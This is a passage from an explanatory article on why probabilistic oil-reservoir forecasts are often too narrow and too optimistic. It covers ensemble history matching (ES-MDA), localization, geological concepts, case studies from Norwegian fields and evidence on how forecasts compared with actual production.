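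Adding ensemble members therefore does not fix the problem of using data twice. The test is weaker evidence of how well ES-MDA would perform on a reservoir, because the problem was easy. The sine curve is almost straight over the range that mattered, and the measurement equalled the value predicted from the prior mean, so the methods had to narrow the distribution but hardly had to move it.

Even with the right total weight, equal steps can overcorrect at the start, when the simulated production is farthest from the measurements. In a small artificial reservoir, Emerick found that decreasing α at each step reduced this overcorrection of the permeability. For example, the values 15, 7.5, 3.75 and 1.875 satisfy the condition and keep the first step small.

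Some double use of data is harder to spot. For example, cumulative production is the sum of the monthly volumes, so a team that fits its models to both as if they were independent counts the same measurements twice.

### Chance correlations and ensemble collapse

The ensemble's spread can be unrealistic even when the data are weighted correctly. The update uses a vast number of covariances estimated from the ensemble. In an ensemble of 100 models, two unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, by chance. The update treats this correlation as real, so it changes the unrelated input and reduces its variance.

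A simulated measurement with a variance of 400 and an error variance of 100, as in the well test, removes on average only 0.8% of the variance of an unrelated input. But a hundred independent measurements of this kind would remove more than half of that variance, although they contain no information about the input. In extreme cases the members become almost identical, which engineers call ensemble collapse.

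A small ensemble also limits the updates the algorithm can make. Unless the algorithm is modified, each updated member is a weighted sum of the initial members, so with an ensemble of 100, the algorithm can adjust only 100 weights per updated member, however many measurements it has to match.

Localization reduces both problems. It multiplies each entry of the gain by a factor between 0 and 1 that usually shrinks with distance from the well. Lima and colleagues used a curve that starts at 1, falls to about 0.21 at a chosen critical length and reaches zero at twice that length. With a critical length of 2 km, a measurement has no effect on anything more than 4 km away. The algorithm can then use different combinations of members in different parts of the field, which gives it more freedom to match the data.

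Lima and colleagues found out how much this mattered in a real offshore field in Brazil's Campos Basin, where the operator had drilled 43 wells over 18 years. The field's engineers had built 500 realizations, and the simulated production covered the measurements reasonably well at most wells. The data consisted of 26,703 monthly measurements of oil and water rates, more than 50 for each realization. Lima and colleagues used data-space inversion, which applies the ES-MDA update directly to the simulated production, past and future, and leaves the rock models unchanged.

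Without localization, the variance shrank so severely that the ensemble showed signs of collapse, and the researchers left those results out of the paper. With localization, the average mismatch with the data fell from 32.19 to 0.55, where about 0.5 is ideal. The forecasts were broadly similar to those from rock models fitted with ES-MDA, but predicted more water. Lima and colleagues did not compare either method's forecasts with later production, so they did not test whether the remaining range was the right width.

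Distance is an imperfect guide to which correlations are real. A long channel may connect two distant wells, and localization would then discard useful information. Some inputs, such as a factor that applies to the whole field, have no location. In geothermal reservoirs, hot fluid rising from below can affect temperatures far away, so instead of using distance, de Beer and colleagues drew 50 new samples from the existing members, recalculated the gain for each sample and weakened the entries that varied most.

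Another remedy is to inflate the ensemble itself, which is different from inflating the data errors with α. After each update, the algorithm stretches the members around their mean:

stretched member = mean + ρ × (member − mean)

To choose ρ, de Beer and colleagues gave every member some extra random numbers unrelated to the reservoir. Any spread these numbers lost in the update was due to chance, so they used the loss to decide how much to widen the spread of everything else. The factor was typically between 1.01 and 1.05 per step. Inflation leaves the mean unchanged, so it cannot correct an error that all the members share. It also cannot create a fault or channel that no member contains, because it only enlarges existing differences.

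De Beer and colleagues tested whether a fitted ensemble still contained the truth. They built an artificial three-dimensional geothermal reservoir with nine wells and a vertical fault, added noise to its simulated measurements, and fitted a 100-member ensemble to them. The members used a coarser grid than the true reservoir, with 8,788 cells instead of 13,383. In each cell, the researchers checked whether the true permeability lay inside the central 95% of the members' values. It did in 99.6% of cells before fitting and 94.7% afterwards, although the members had become much more alike. In a separate comparison, the share of cells was 94.6% for the plain method, 96.3% with localization and 98.7% with inflation.

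The plain method's coverage was therefore close to the ideal 95%. But the 8,788 cells are not independent tests, since neighbouring cells have similar permeabilities and there was only one true reservoir. The researchers had also drawn that reservoir from the same prior as the ensemble, so the assumed geology was correct by design. Inflation's 98.7% doesn't make it the best of the three methods either, because making an ensemble too wide can always raise its coverage. De Beer and colleagues caution that these percentages don't establish that the posterior is accurate. Checking that would have required a method such as MCMC, which would have taken a prohibitive amount of computation.

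### Errors in the data and the simulator

The matrix C_e determines how closely the models have to match the data. Emerick writes that most published history matches treat measurement errors as independent and so set every covariance in this matrix to zero. But errors at the same well are often correlated, for example because one badly calibrated gauge supplied all the readings.

Suppose a team runs ten well tests instead of one, and their average is 120. Each test has an error variance of 100, but 64 of this comes from a gauge fault that affects all ten equally. Averaging reduces the remaining 36 to 3.6 but leaves the 64 unchanged, so the average has an error variance of 67.6. Combined with the prior variance of 400, this gives a posterior variance of 58. If the team assumes the errors are independent, it will use an error variance of 10 and get a posterior variance of 9.8.

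Localization would not help, because the faulty gauge is next to the rock in question. The correct C_e would solve the problem, but the team can't learn the size of the shared error from ten readings that all contain it. The team needs a second gauge or a calibration record.

The simulator has errors of its own, due to coarse grids, simplified physics and too few adjustable inputs. Most history matches neglect these as well, according to Emerick. If the coarse grid makes water reach a well too late in every member, the update will raise the permeability until the simulated water arrives on time, and all the members will share the same error. They will match the data closely and agree with one another, but may be wrong about the next well.

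A crude remedy is to add to C_e a second matrix for the simulator's errors. The data then have less influence, and the ensemble's spread stays wider. Emerick did much the same in two test problems by deliberately overstating the variance of the data errors, and cites earlier work in which this partly compensated for an imperfect model. But the calculation treats the simulator's errors as random and zero on average, whereas a coarse grid may delay the simulated water every time. Lima and colleagues accept that such assumptions are unlikely to hold.

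Some simulations fail to finish. When de Beer and colleagues used a 200-member ensemble to model a real volcanic system, about 72% of the first-round simulations failed. They replaced the failed members with random draws based mainly on the successful ones. This keeps the ensemble at full size, but if one kind of rock causes most of the failures, the fitted ensemble may contain too little of it.

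A careful reader could find signs of some of these problems. Hatløy and colleagues ask operators to report any localization and the errors they assumed for the data and the simulator. They also ask operators to explain why any sharp reduction in an input's uncertainty from prior to posterior is valid.

A good match to historical data can mislead a team with an ensemble just as it can with a single model, as the UNISIM-I-H problem shows. Its artificial measurements came from a detailed reference model with 3.5 million active cells, while the ensemble's models had only 37,000 cells each. At several wells, the production simulated from the 500 initial realizations did not span the reference data. Lima and colleagues again used data-space inversion, this time with 9,900 measurements. Without localization, the updated production matched the historical data reasonably well at every well, but the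 forecast ranges were clearly too narrow and missed the reference. Localization improved the forecast ranges considerably, but they still missed the reference at some wells, especially those that the initial ensemble had covered poorly. Rock models fitted with ES-MDA had the same problem.

A poor prior ensemble can sometimes still give reasonable forecasts after fitting. In a smaller test, Lima and colleagues chose a reference whose production lay outside the prior ensemble's P10 to P90 range, and the fitted forecasts still came reasonably close to it. Such a reference can resemble some of the members, since a fifth of their forecasts also lie outside that range. When the members' forecasts don't span the measurements, Lima and colleagues recommend revising the prior ensemble before fitting it. A team can check this only at wells that have already produced.

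## How the geological concept limits what an ensemble can show

Before anyone generates a realization, a geologist has to choose a geological concept, which some sources call a scenario. The concept is an assumed account of how the rock formed and is laid out, for example as winding river channels or flat sheets of beach sand. Random simulation varies the details within the concept, and history matching adjusts those details, but neither replaces the concept.

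One of the two artificial fields in Kahrobaei's thesis is the Egg model. Its standard version, published in *The egg model*, has 101 realizations, all of them reservoirs of channels. If a real field consisted of sheets, 101 models of channels could agree closely and all be wrong. Aanonsen, Tveit and Alerini (2019), in *Using Bayesian Model Probability with ensemble methods to quantify uncertainty*, note that engineers typically fit their models under a single geological concept, even though several are often plausible at the start.

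### Spread within and between concepts

The law of total variance shows how much a single concept can hide. It splits the variance of a forecast into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the concepts + variance of the concepts' means

Both parts are weighted by the probability of each concept.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 60% chance that its reservoir consists of sheets and a 40% chance that it consists of channels. The numbers are invented. Realizations of sheets forecast 100 million barrels on average, and realizations of channels forecast 70. Within each concept, the standard deviation is 10. The overall mean is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88, and the two parts are

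within = 0.6 × 10² + 0.4 × 10² = 100

between = 0.6 × (100 − 88)² + 0.4 × (70 − 88)² = 216

The total variance is 316, a standard deviation of 17.8.

If the team models only the sheets, its ensemble has a standard deviation of 10 and leaves out more than two-thirds of the variance. If the forecasts are normally distributed, the P10 to P90 range is 87 to 113. That range has an 80% chance of containing the outcome if the rock consists of sheets, but only about a 4% chance if it consists of channels. Given the team's own probabilities for sheets and channels, the expected coverage is 50%. More realizations of sheets would only make the estimate of the sheets-only standard deviation more precise.

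An ensemble that includes both concepts in the right proportions has a P10 of 63, a P50 of 91 and a P90 of 110. The P50 is typical of neither concept, since it is a low case for sheets (the 18th percentile) and an extremely high one for channels (the 98th). At a November 2024 workshop recorded in FORCE's *The Uncertainty Study* (2024), a speaker asked whether a team should pick a single model close to such a P50. One group replied that there is only one distribution, so its P50 is still valid, but that engineers could design the platform's equipment around something like the P30 and P70. In this example those are about 76 and 100, and each is an ordinary outcome under one of the concepts.

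### One seismic image, many concepts

Much of the evidence for a concept comes from seismic images, which geologists make by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes. In *What do you think this is?*, Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007) tested how far geologists agree about such an image. They built an artificial cross-section of the crust on a computer, so they knew the right answer, and calculated the seismic image it would produce. The section contained a fault that had slipped one way as the crust stretched and then the opposite way as the crust was squeezed, which geologists call inversion. In 2005 and 2006, 412 people at conferences, workshops and universities interpreted the image.

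Only 10% of participants drew inversion on a single fault, as in the original. The figure rises to 21% if it includes everyone who marked both stretching and squeezing anywhere in the section. The most common answer was squeezing alone, at 26%, and 32% of the drawings were too unclear to classify. Among the drawings that could be classified, 31% showed inversion and 38% showed squeezing alone, so a vote among the participants would have selected the wrong concept.

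Among students, 76% were wrong, the same share as among participants with more than 15 years in the field. Two of the most experienced participants marked the same two features as faults, though neither was a fault in the original. The specialist in squeezed crust drew them as faults caused by squeezing, and the specialist in stretched crust drew them as faults caused by stretching. But examples like this can exaggerate the effect of specialism. Across the whole group, 29% of the specialists in squeezed crust gave the squeezing answer, compared with 27% of the other specialists.

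Participants who used more techniques to interpret the image did better. Bond and colleagues counted techniques such as tracing the layers, drawing along the faults and sketching how the structure had developed. Of those who used one technique, 13% found inversion, compared with 25% of those who used two and 52% of those who used three. People who knew more may also have used more techniques, so this doesn't prove that the techniques helped.

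The error rates are weak evidence of how often a working oil company's team would be wrong. Bond and colleagues designed the image to allow several realistic interpretations, and the participants had no wells, no location and no chance to revise their answers, all of which a company's team usually has. But such a team tends to settle on one concept early, according to Clare Bond's later review, *Uncertainty in Structural Interpretation* (2015). In the 1890s, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended keeping several working hypotheses, and the review finds that geologists still rarely do. It also cites an experiment in which six interpreters received extra data partway through and showed signs of holding on to their first interpretation.

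### Ten organizations and one artificial field

Different starting assumptions can also produce very different forecasts from the same production data. The best-known test of this is PUNQ-S3, part of a European project on production forecasts with ten universities, research institutes and oil companies. The project set out to study what the European Union's research database, CORDIS, calls the "not so evident relation" between a good history match and a good forecast.

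One of the participants built an artificial reservoir based on a real field. *4D Seismic History Matching Incorporating Unsupervised Learning* (2019) describes it as small, with 1,761 active grid cells and six production wells. A strong aquifer borders it to the north and west, and a sealing fault to the east and south. The other participants received well data, some geological information and eight years of production data with random errors added. The wells were shut for three of those years. The participants then had to forecast the total oil produced after 16.5 years and say how uncertain their forecast was.

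*Methods for quantifying the uncertainty of production forecasts* (Floris, Bush and colleagues, 2001) compared the forecasts that participants made using different approaches. For many of the approaches, the true production was outside the predicted range. The starting models and the parameterization (the choice of what to let vary) influenced the range most. The participants had chosen both before fitting anything to the production data.

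Barker, Cuypers and Holden (2001), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Production Forecasts*, revisited the problem with results from three more methods, including Markov chain Monte Carlo, and argued for a somewhat different interpretation. They define the aim as finding the posterior distribution, which follows from the prior, the production data and the assumed measurement errors. By that definition, a range that misses the truth does not by itself show that the method failed. The method may have calculated the right posterior from a poor prior, or the truth may fall outside even a correct range.

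Errors can also come from the method or its implementation. Floris and colleagues had reported that randomized maximum likelihood, which fits each realization to its own randomly altered copy of the data, gave biased results. Gao, Zafari and Reynolds later disputed this in *Quantifying Uncertainty for the PUNQ-S3 Problem in a Bayesian Setting*. With what they regard as a correct implementation, the range contained the true production and showed no bias. An ensemble Kalman filter gave a range of similar width.

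That reply explains one of the misses blamed on the starting models, but not the others. The test also has only one true outcome, so the participants' misses are not independent, and counting them can't measure any method's coverage. PUNQ-S3 better supports a narrower point, that the same eight years of data allowed very different ranges and that choices made before the fitting accounted for much of the difference. Researchers still use the field as a benchmark, for example in *Mitigating loss of variance in ensemble data assimilation* (2025).

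### Maria: a smaller shift than the range

Maria is an oil field in the Norwegian Sea that began producing in 2017. Its operator, Wintershall Dea, tested a plan to add two production wells and one injection well under two geological concepts. The first was a "layer cake" of continuous beds. The second consisted of tidal bars, which are ridges of sand built by tidal currents, and included the boundaries between beds. *Ensemble Modelling* (Kronberger, 2022) reports that forecasts of the extra oil from the plan varied by about 40% either way within each concept, while the difference between the two concepts was only 15%.

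Kronberger uses the comparison to warn that a range "can create a comfort feeling" when it rests on one concept. The warning is sound, but these numbers support it only weakly. Assume that the 40% marks the P10 and P90, the forecasts are normally distributed, and the tidal bars are the lower case. If the layer cake's mean is 100, the tidal bars' mean is 85, and the standard deviations are about 31 and 27. With the concepts weighted equally, the average variance within them is 839 and the variance between them is 56, so the choice of concept accounts for about 6% of the total. If the 40% instead marks two standard deviations, the share is about 14%. In either case, an ensemble built on just one of the concepts would have shown most of the combined uncertainty.

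Even so, a modest shift can considerably change the chance of a bad outcome. On the first set of assumptions, the chance that the plan produces less than 60 is 10% with the layer cake and 17% with the tidal bars. That difference would matter to a company that needed 60 to recover its costs. The shift might also have been larger for a different plan, because wells in other positions might depend more on whether oil can cross the boundaries between beds. A third concept might have differed more from the first two. The team could only learn that the shift was small by building the second ensemble.

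### Edvard Grieg: the wrong direction of flow

On Edvard Grieg, another Norwegian field, the forecasts were far too low. Production began in November 2015, and the operator, Aker BP, has since roughly doubled its reserves estimate. The plateau, the period of steady maximum production, became five years longer than planned. In *Ensemble Methodology on Edvard Grieg*, Durand (2025) blames the low forecasts on models that failed to capture the uncertainty. The models kept predicting water production earlier than the engineers thought right, but the engineers could find no geological reason for the water to arrive later.

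Mistakes of this kind are easy to make in this rock because some of its variation is too fine to appear in seismic images. Sand from ancient desert dunes has a permeability of 5 to 15 darcies (5,000 to 15,000 millidarcies), while silty conglomerate, a mixture of pebbles and fine sediment, has less than one millidarcy. A model that has conglomerate in place of dune sand can therefore underestimate permeability by a factor of 5,000 or more.

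Repeated seismic surveys, known as 4D seismic, can show where fluids have moved between surveys. In the 2018 model, water pushed the oil up from below, but that year's survey showed water coming in from the sides. All realizations based on the model's geological concept would have had water rising from the bottom, however many were generated.

The team then built an ensemble around one main concept and compared the amount of oil in each member before and after fitting. The range was still too narrow and did not include the upside. The team therefore built a separate ensemble for each concept, fitted each one to the data, and combined the results, an approach Durand calls an "ensemble of ensembles". It also included the 4D seismic in the history matching. To save time, it compared changes in rock properties, which took about three minutes per realization, instead of simulating a full seismic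 image, which could take up to thirty.

Aker BP's own estimate of the benefit is $40 million in net present value, partly from better well placement. A closer match to seismic data used in the fitting doesn't show that the new forecast ranges have the right width. The low reserves also can't be attributed entirely to the geological concept, because a company can raise its reserves by drilling more wells. The seismic survey is stronger evidence because it contradicted the model on a specific physical point that production data had left unresolved.

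### Why independent uncertainties cancel

An ensemble can be too narrow even when every input has a wide distribution. In the Maria field, large uncertainties in the rock properties did not produce a wide range of estimates for the total oil in the ground. Kronberger attributes this partly to cancellation between zones. If the computer draws each zone's properties independently, a rich draw in one zone tends to offset a poor one in another.

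Suppose a reservoir has n equal zones. Each holds an uncertain volume of oil with mean μ and standard deviation s, and ρ is the correlation between any two zones. The variance of the total has n terms for the zones themselves and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of total = n s² + n(n − 1) ρ s²

Taking the square root and dividing by the mean of the total, nμ, gives the relative spread:

relative spread of total = (s/μ) × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

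The square root is the factor by which the relative spread shrinks from a single zone to the total of all zones. The table applies it to ten zones whose volumes are normally distributed, each with a mean of 10 million barrels and a standard deviation of 3 million.

| Correlation between zones | Factor | P10 to P90 of the total, million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 88 to 112 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 78 to 122 |
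| 0.5 | 0.74 | 71 to 129 |
| 1 | 1 | 62 to 138 |

A team that assumes the zones are independent when their correlation is 0.5 reports a range less than half as wide as it should be. Zones often share errors. For example, if engineers convert the seismic image to depths with the wrong sound velocity, they may place every zone too high or too low. Kronberger recommends adding dependencies between the zones, along with uncertainty about the structure, the depths of the fluid boundaries and the geological model.

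A shared geological concept creates correlation between zones. In the sheets-and-channels example, suppose that the forecasts of 100 and 70 apply to each of ten zones, which share the same concept but otherwise vary independently. The correlation between zones is then 216 ÷ 316, or 0.68. Averaging the ten zones reduces the variance within the concepts from 100 to 10, but the variance between them stays at 216. A team that models only sheets would report a standard deviation of 3.2 for the average, although the correct figure is 15. Modeling many independent parts in detail makes the team's forecast look much more certain but does not reduce the largest source of error, which is uncertainty about the concept.

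The same thing can happen when a team varies many inputs around a base case. A ConocoPhillips speaker at FORCE's August 2024 workshop, an earlier one in the same series, warned that this widens the extremes but narrows the distribution, which makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

The formula also applies to the members of an ensemble. If n members have errors of equal typical size that have correlation ρ and average zero over many problems, the square root gives the typical error of their mean as a fraction of one member's typical error. This fraction approaches √ρ as n grows. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of even a thousand members still has 71% of one member's typical error. The same limit applies to neural networks that tend to make the same mistakes.

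### Several concepts, and what they cost

The direct remedy is to build realizations under several concepts. FORCE's August session included a field with very little data, no base case, and several concepts with similar probabilities. The modellers allowed for one or two lobes of sediment, three ways of matching layers between wells, and alternative treatments of the rock's properties. They ran hundreds of combinations, discarded those that contradicted the well data, and selected a set for flow simulation that still covered the different concepts. They had not yet tested how to fit this set to production data.

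Computation becomes a serious constraint when ensembles are fitted to data. For a 100-member ensemble, four ES-MDA updates and a forecast take 500 simulations. Heriot-Watt University's Watt Field, an artificial test problem, has 81 reservoir models based on different interpretations. Building and fitting a full ensemble around each would take 40,500 simulations. Kronberger considers it impractical to run an ensemble for every possible concept and suggests examining several but building ensembles for only a few. One group at the August session favoured starting with simple single models to learn which choices matter. The base case is therefore useful for testing a concept with little computation, although a single model can't show how the concept's effect varies from one realization to another.

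Where geological concepts differ by degree, a team can treat the difference as another uncertain parameter. *Coupling geologically consistent geostatistical history matching with parameter uncertainty quantification* did this with the variogram, allowing the horizontal ranges to vary by a factor of two and the vertical ranges by a factor of three. In *Surrogate Model for Geological CO2 Storage*, Han, Hamon and colleagues (2023) similarly treated quantities such as the mean and standard deviation of log-permeability as uncertain. Their method had to evaluate on the order of 100,000 models, so they trained a neural network on 2,000 simulations to replace the simulator.

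Han and colleagues had meant to include the horizontal correlation length, which sets the variogram's range. But the monitoring wells were fairly close to the injection wells, and the measurements contained no useful information about it, so they held it fixed during history matching. That is understandable if the aim is to learn its value, but in an honest forecast, an input that the data cannot determine should keep its full prior range. Varying such parameters also leaves the type of rock model unchanged. Different correlation lengths give larger or smaller patches, but not a network of winding channels.

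When an ensemble includes several concepts, someone has to assign each one a weight, and the low case can depend heavily on those weights. In the original example of sheets and channels, the P10 was 63 with a 40% weight on channels. It rises to 70 if that weight is 20%, and to 84 if it is 5%. Geologists might reasonably disagree about the weight by that much.

Production data could in principle settle the matter. Bayes' rule gives each concept a new weight:

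new weight of concept k = (prior weight of k × probability of the data under k) ÷ (sum of the same product over all concepts)

Aanonsen and colleagues set out this method but warn that the weights are very sensitive to "everything", including the amount of data and the assumed errors. In a simplified example, two concepts start with equal weights, and each predicts a single value for each of 100 measurements with independent, normally distributed errors. The squared differences between prediction and measurement, each divided by the assumed error variance, add up to 100 for the first concept and 110 for the second. The first is then e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as the second, which keeps a weight of only 0.7%. If the assumed standard deviations were doubled, the second would keep 22%.

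More data can make this worse when the models are inaccurate. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016) describes a study of the risk of underestimating uncertainty when engineers fit realistic but inaccurate models to large amounts of field data. A small, systematic fault in the simulator can make one concept fit slightly better at every measurement, and the formula multiplies these small advantages until that concept has nearly all the weight.

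The formula also gives zero weight to any concept that nobody proposed, whatever the data show, because that concept's prior weight is zero. The weights of the proposed concepts still add up to 100%. If the two concepts above had fitted far worse, with sums of 600 and 610, their weights would have been the same. A team should therefore check whether any of its concepts fits acceptably before comparing them. The Watt Field test includes this difficulty by design, since the true reservoir is not one of the 81 models.

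A second opinion can help. Participants in FORCE's August session reported that partner companies often gave very different answers when asked for their own low and high cases. But partners often have similar training and the same seismic data, and in the experiment by Bond and colleagues the most popular answer was wrong. A company can judge how much to widen a range for concepts that nobody has suggested only if it knows how often outcomes fell outside the ranges of its earlier forecasts.

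## How probabilistic oil forecasts compared with actual production

Norway keeps the records needed to compare probabilistic oil forecasts with actual production. An operator that wants to develop an oil field there has to give the authorities a low, a mean and a high production forecast for each year of the field's life. Production figures are public. The forecasts are confidential, but the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which collects them, let Bratvold and colleagues compare the two as long as they named no fields or companies.

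### The first four years of 32 fields

The study covers fields for which companies made their final investment decisions between 1995 and 2017. It focuses on the first four years of production, because later production adds much less to a project's value and often depends on wells that were not in the original plan. If a field started late, the researchers moved its forecast to the actual start year so that the delay would not count as an error in the production forecast.

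Only 32 of the 56 fields had usable ranges for this comparison. The sample leaves out some forecasts because operators had omitted the low and high values or set both equal to the mean.

| | Below P10 | Below central forecast | Below P90 | Between P10 and P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| The 32 fields | 59% | 84% | 90% | 31% |

About 30% of the fields produced less than half of their mean forecast.

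Bad luck is unlikely to explain why only 10 of the 32 fields landed inside their ranges. If each field had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the expected number would be 32 × 0.8, or about 26, with a standard deviation of √(32 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.3. The actual number was almost seven standard deviations lower, and the chance of ten or fewer is about three in a billion. The fields were not fully independent, since they lie in the same waters and share contractors and methods. But even if they were equivalent to only eight independent fields, the chance of three or fewer landing inside their ranges would be about 1%.

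The 31% figure may still make the forecasts look worse than they were, because of how the researchers calculated the four-year ranges. Operators had reported a range for each year but not for the four years together, so Bratvold and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each year's mean and P10, then added the four means and the four variances. Adding variances assumes that the years' errors are independent, but a field with poor rock is likely to produce less than forecast every year. As with the zones of a reservoir, ignoring this correlation makes the range for the total too narrow, by up to about half over four years.

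### What 71 fields added

Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, largely avoided this problem by using the operators' own ranges for cumulative production. They also added newer fields and recovered forecasts that the earlier study had discarded because of misprints, for a total of 71 fields. In about 80% of the fields with both annual and cumulative forecasts, the cumulative low and high values were the sums of the annual ones. Summing them this way is correct only if a field keeps the same rank among its possible outcomes every year, so these ranges are, if anything, too wide.

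Coverage was still far below 80%:

| Years of production | Fields | Factor needed to correct the mean forecast | Below P10 | Between P10 and P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 0.78 | almost 60% | under 30% |
| 4 | 66 | 0.79 | about 40% | about 50% |
| 10 | 37 | 1.05 | at least 25% | about 50% |

By the tenth year, the mean forecast looks about right, but the comparison is no longer fair because companies had abandoned some disappointing fields and invested more in the good ones.

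The researchers then removed the optimism to see whether the ranges themselves were wide enough. They moved all three values of each forecast down by

shift = mean forecast × (1 − average ratio of actual production to mean forecast)

With an average ratio of 0.8, for example, a forecast of 70, 100 and 120 shifts down to 50, 80 and 100. After this shift, fewer outcomes fell below the P10, but the number above the P90 rose by about as much, so coverage hardly changed. The operators were therefore overconfident as well as optimistic. The true spread on the high side may be even larger, because companies size pipes and processing equipment to match their forecasts, and a field can't produce more than its equipment can handle.

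A second study, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), also included delays. Measured from the promised starting year, average production after two years was only about 60% of the mean forecast. Production over the first four years, discounted at 8.5% a year to reflect the lower value of later oil, fell 30.6% short of the forecast, and 23.7% short with the delays removed. Most of the lost value therefore came from production shortfalls after the fields had started.

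The forecasts did not improve as probabilistic methods spread. In the smoothed trend drawn by Bratvold and colleagues, the production shortfall was about 51% for fields approved in 1996, became a small surplus by 2008, and was back at 51% in 2017. The end of the curve is uncertain because fields approved from 2015 onwards contributed only one to three years of production. Coverage also declined slightly, but the trend explains less than 1% of its year-to-year variation, so it is safer to conclude only that coverage did not improve. Over the same period, the number of papers published each year on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%.

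Nesvold and Bratvold tested whether bad forecasts could be explained by something particular about the field, as engineers often claim. They collected 16 features, including size, water depth, reservoir complexity, the density of appraisal wells (wells drilled to assess a discovery), the year of the decision and the oil price two years before it. They then trained several machine-learning methods on some of the fields and tested them on the rest. None predicted shortfalls or poor forecasts better than the average of the training fields did. Only the official rating of reservoir quality showed some sign of a link, but the authorities update that rating after production begins, so it may partly reflect the outcome.

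With so few fields, the test could easily miss a modest effect. The consultancy Westwood found that 70% of fields with fewer than five wells into the reservoir did not perform as expected, according to E&P, a trade magazine. But 43 of the 70 fields in its full dataset (61%) missed their plans by more than 10% in either direction because of surprises underground. If both figures use the same measure, fields with few wells were only somewhat more likely to miss their plans than fields overall.

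### A forecast from abandoned fields

A company that can't tell which of its forecasts will fail can still ask how similar projects turned out. Reference class forecasting, based on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, makes a method of this. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) gives three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
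2. Establish the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution.

This is called the outside view. The inside view builds a forecast from the details of the project itself, as a reservoir model does. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the correction as moving the forecaster's best guess towards the average of the class and widening the range towards that of the class. For the best guess, this means

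corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

where r runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well such estimates have tracked outcomes before. Suppose similar fields produced 30% of their oil in the first four years, on average, and a team forecasts 40% for its own. If r is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 32%. The Hong Kong study warns that any further adjustment can bring the bias back, so it should rest on strong evidence that the project really is different.

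Nesvold and Bratvold tried the extreme case, in which the team's own production profile gets no weight at all. They took the 19 Norwegian fields that had closed after producing more than 0.5 million cubic metres of oil. Most had started production before 1995. For each one, they rescaled the production curve so that its lifetime and its total production both equalled one, which left only its shape. To forecast a new field, they

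- averaged the 19 shapes, with more weight on fields of similar size;
- stretched the result to the lifetime expected for a field of that size;
- scaled it to the total volume of oil that the operator expected to recover; and
- multiplied the cumulative curve by 0.4 for the P10 and 1.6 for the P90.

Suppose an operator expects a field to produce 100 million barrels in total, and the averaged curve puts 35% of that in the first four years. The central forecast for those years is then 35 million barrels, with a P10 of 14 million and a P90 of 56 million. The method uses no flow simulation, and its range extends 60% below and above the central forecast for every field.

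The reference forecast performed much better than the operators' forecasts. Average production was almost equal to the reference forecast, and about the right share of outcomes fell inside its range. The researchers also used a score that penalizes both distance from the outcome and unnecessarily wide ranges, so a forecaster could not score well just by giving very wide ranges. The operators' forecasts scored worse than the reference forecast in every year from the second to the tenth.

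Nesvold and Bratvold call this a "zero-skill" forecast, which is slightly unfair to the operators because it uses their estimate of the total volume. It replaces their view of how quickly the oil would come out and how uncertain that was. It is less clear whether the totals are biased too. According to the Norwegian government's *Recovery of proven resources*, fields had increased their oil reserves by an average factor of 1.68 between the original plan and 2010, partly through later measures to recover more. But Carstens (2021), in *BAD NEWS*, reports a consultant's finding that for some 40 fields on stream since 2010, reserves in the approved plans were on average almost 20% higher than after start-up. The factors of 0.4 and 1.6 are also rough estimates from past data, so the good coverage is less impressive than if the researchers had derived the width from theory.

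They also tried correcting the operators' forecasts directly. After four years of production, the best multipliers were 0.42 for the P10, 0.79 for the mean and 0.99 for the P90. The high case was about right, but the low case was more than twice as high as it should have been. A second version ignored the operators' low and high values and calculated all three numbers from the mean, so that a mean forecast of 100 became a P10 of 31, a mean of 79 and a P90 of 113. The operators' ranges were too narrow, and because the second version performed just as well, their widths also seem to have held little information about which fields were more uncertain than others, which no single multiplier can fix.

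Corrections of this kind can go out of date. When Nesvold and Bratvold fitted their correction to fields that started by 2013 and applied it to later ones, the forecast ranges improved a great deal, but production still fell well short of the corrected mean. A master's thesis, *Debiasing Production Forecasts Through Reference Class Forecasting* (Jehan and Storsveen, 2020), had better results with a similar approach, raising coverage over the first six years from 33% to 77%.

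### Why the ranges were too narrow

Part of the cause is what goes into the models. ExxonMobil reviewed 12 of its major projects and found that the initial descriptions of the rock were too homogeneous, especially where there were no data to the contrary, according to JPT's *Assessing Production Forecast Accuracy*. Preferentially drilling in good rock adds to the problem. According to a separate JPT article, simplified models can overpredict production because real geology and physics are more complex.

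Teams also make many choices before they consider uncertainty. Townsend (2024), in *Looking Back!*, a talk for FORCE, compares the work to climbing a tree: at each fork a team picks one branch, such as a direction for the seismic survey or a way of processing the data, and then applies uncertainty only around the reference case at the end. In one example, a well drilled in about 1977 found two reservoir zones, and the team dismissed two or three metres of oil in the lower zone as insignificant. Decades later, someone examined the rock samples for another reason and found seven to nine metres stained with oil. No range built around the original interpretation would have included that much. As on Edvard Grieg, the team had underestimated the oil, so leaving out alternatives to early choices can explain why ranges are narrow, but not why Norwegian forecasts were usually too high.

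People also give ranges that are too narrow when no model is involved. *Bias and Uncertainty* (Marc Bond, 2024) describes an experiment, published by E. Capen in 1976, in which participants answered ten general-knowledge questions with ranges at requested confidence levels from 30% to 98%. Only about 20% to 40% of the ranges contained the answer, and participants struggled to widen their ranges when asked for more confidence. Experts did no better. The participants had no project to get approved, so at least some overconfidence must be unintentional. A reservoir team makes the same kind of judgement when it chooses the distributions for its ensemble's inputs.

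The inside view makes this worse. A team that concentrates on its own field can give a good reason why each known problem won't occur, and may never ask how often some problem occurred elsewhere. Bratvold and colleagues accept that nobody can predict which geological surprise or drilling delay will affect a particular field, but a forecast can still account for how often such problems occurred in past projects.

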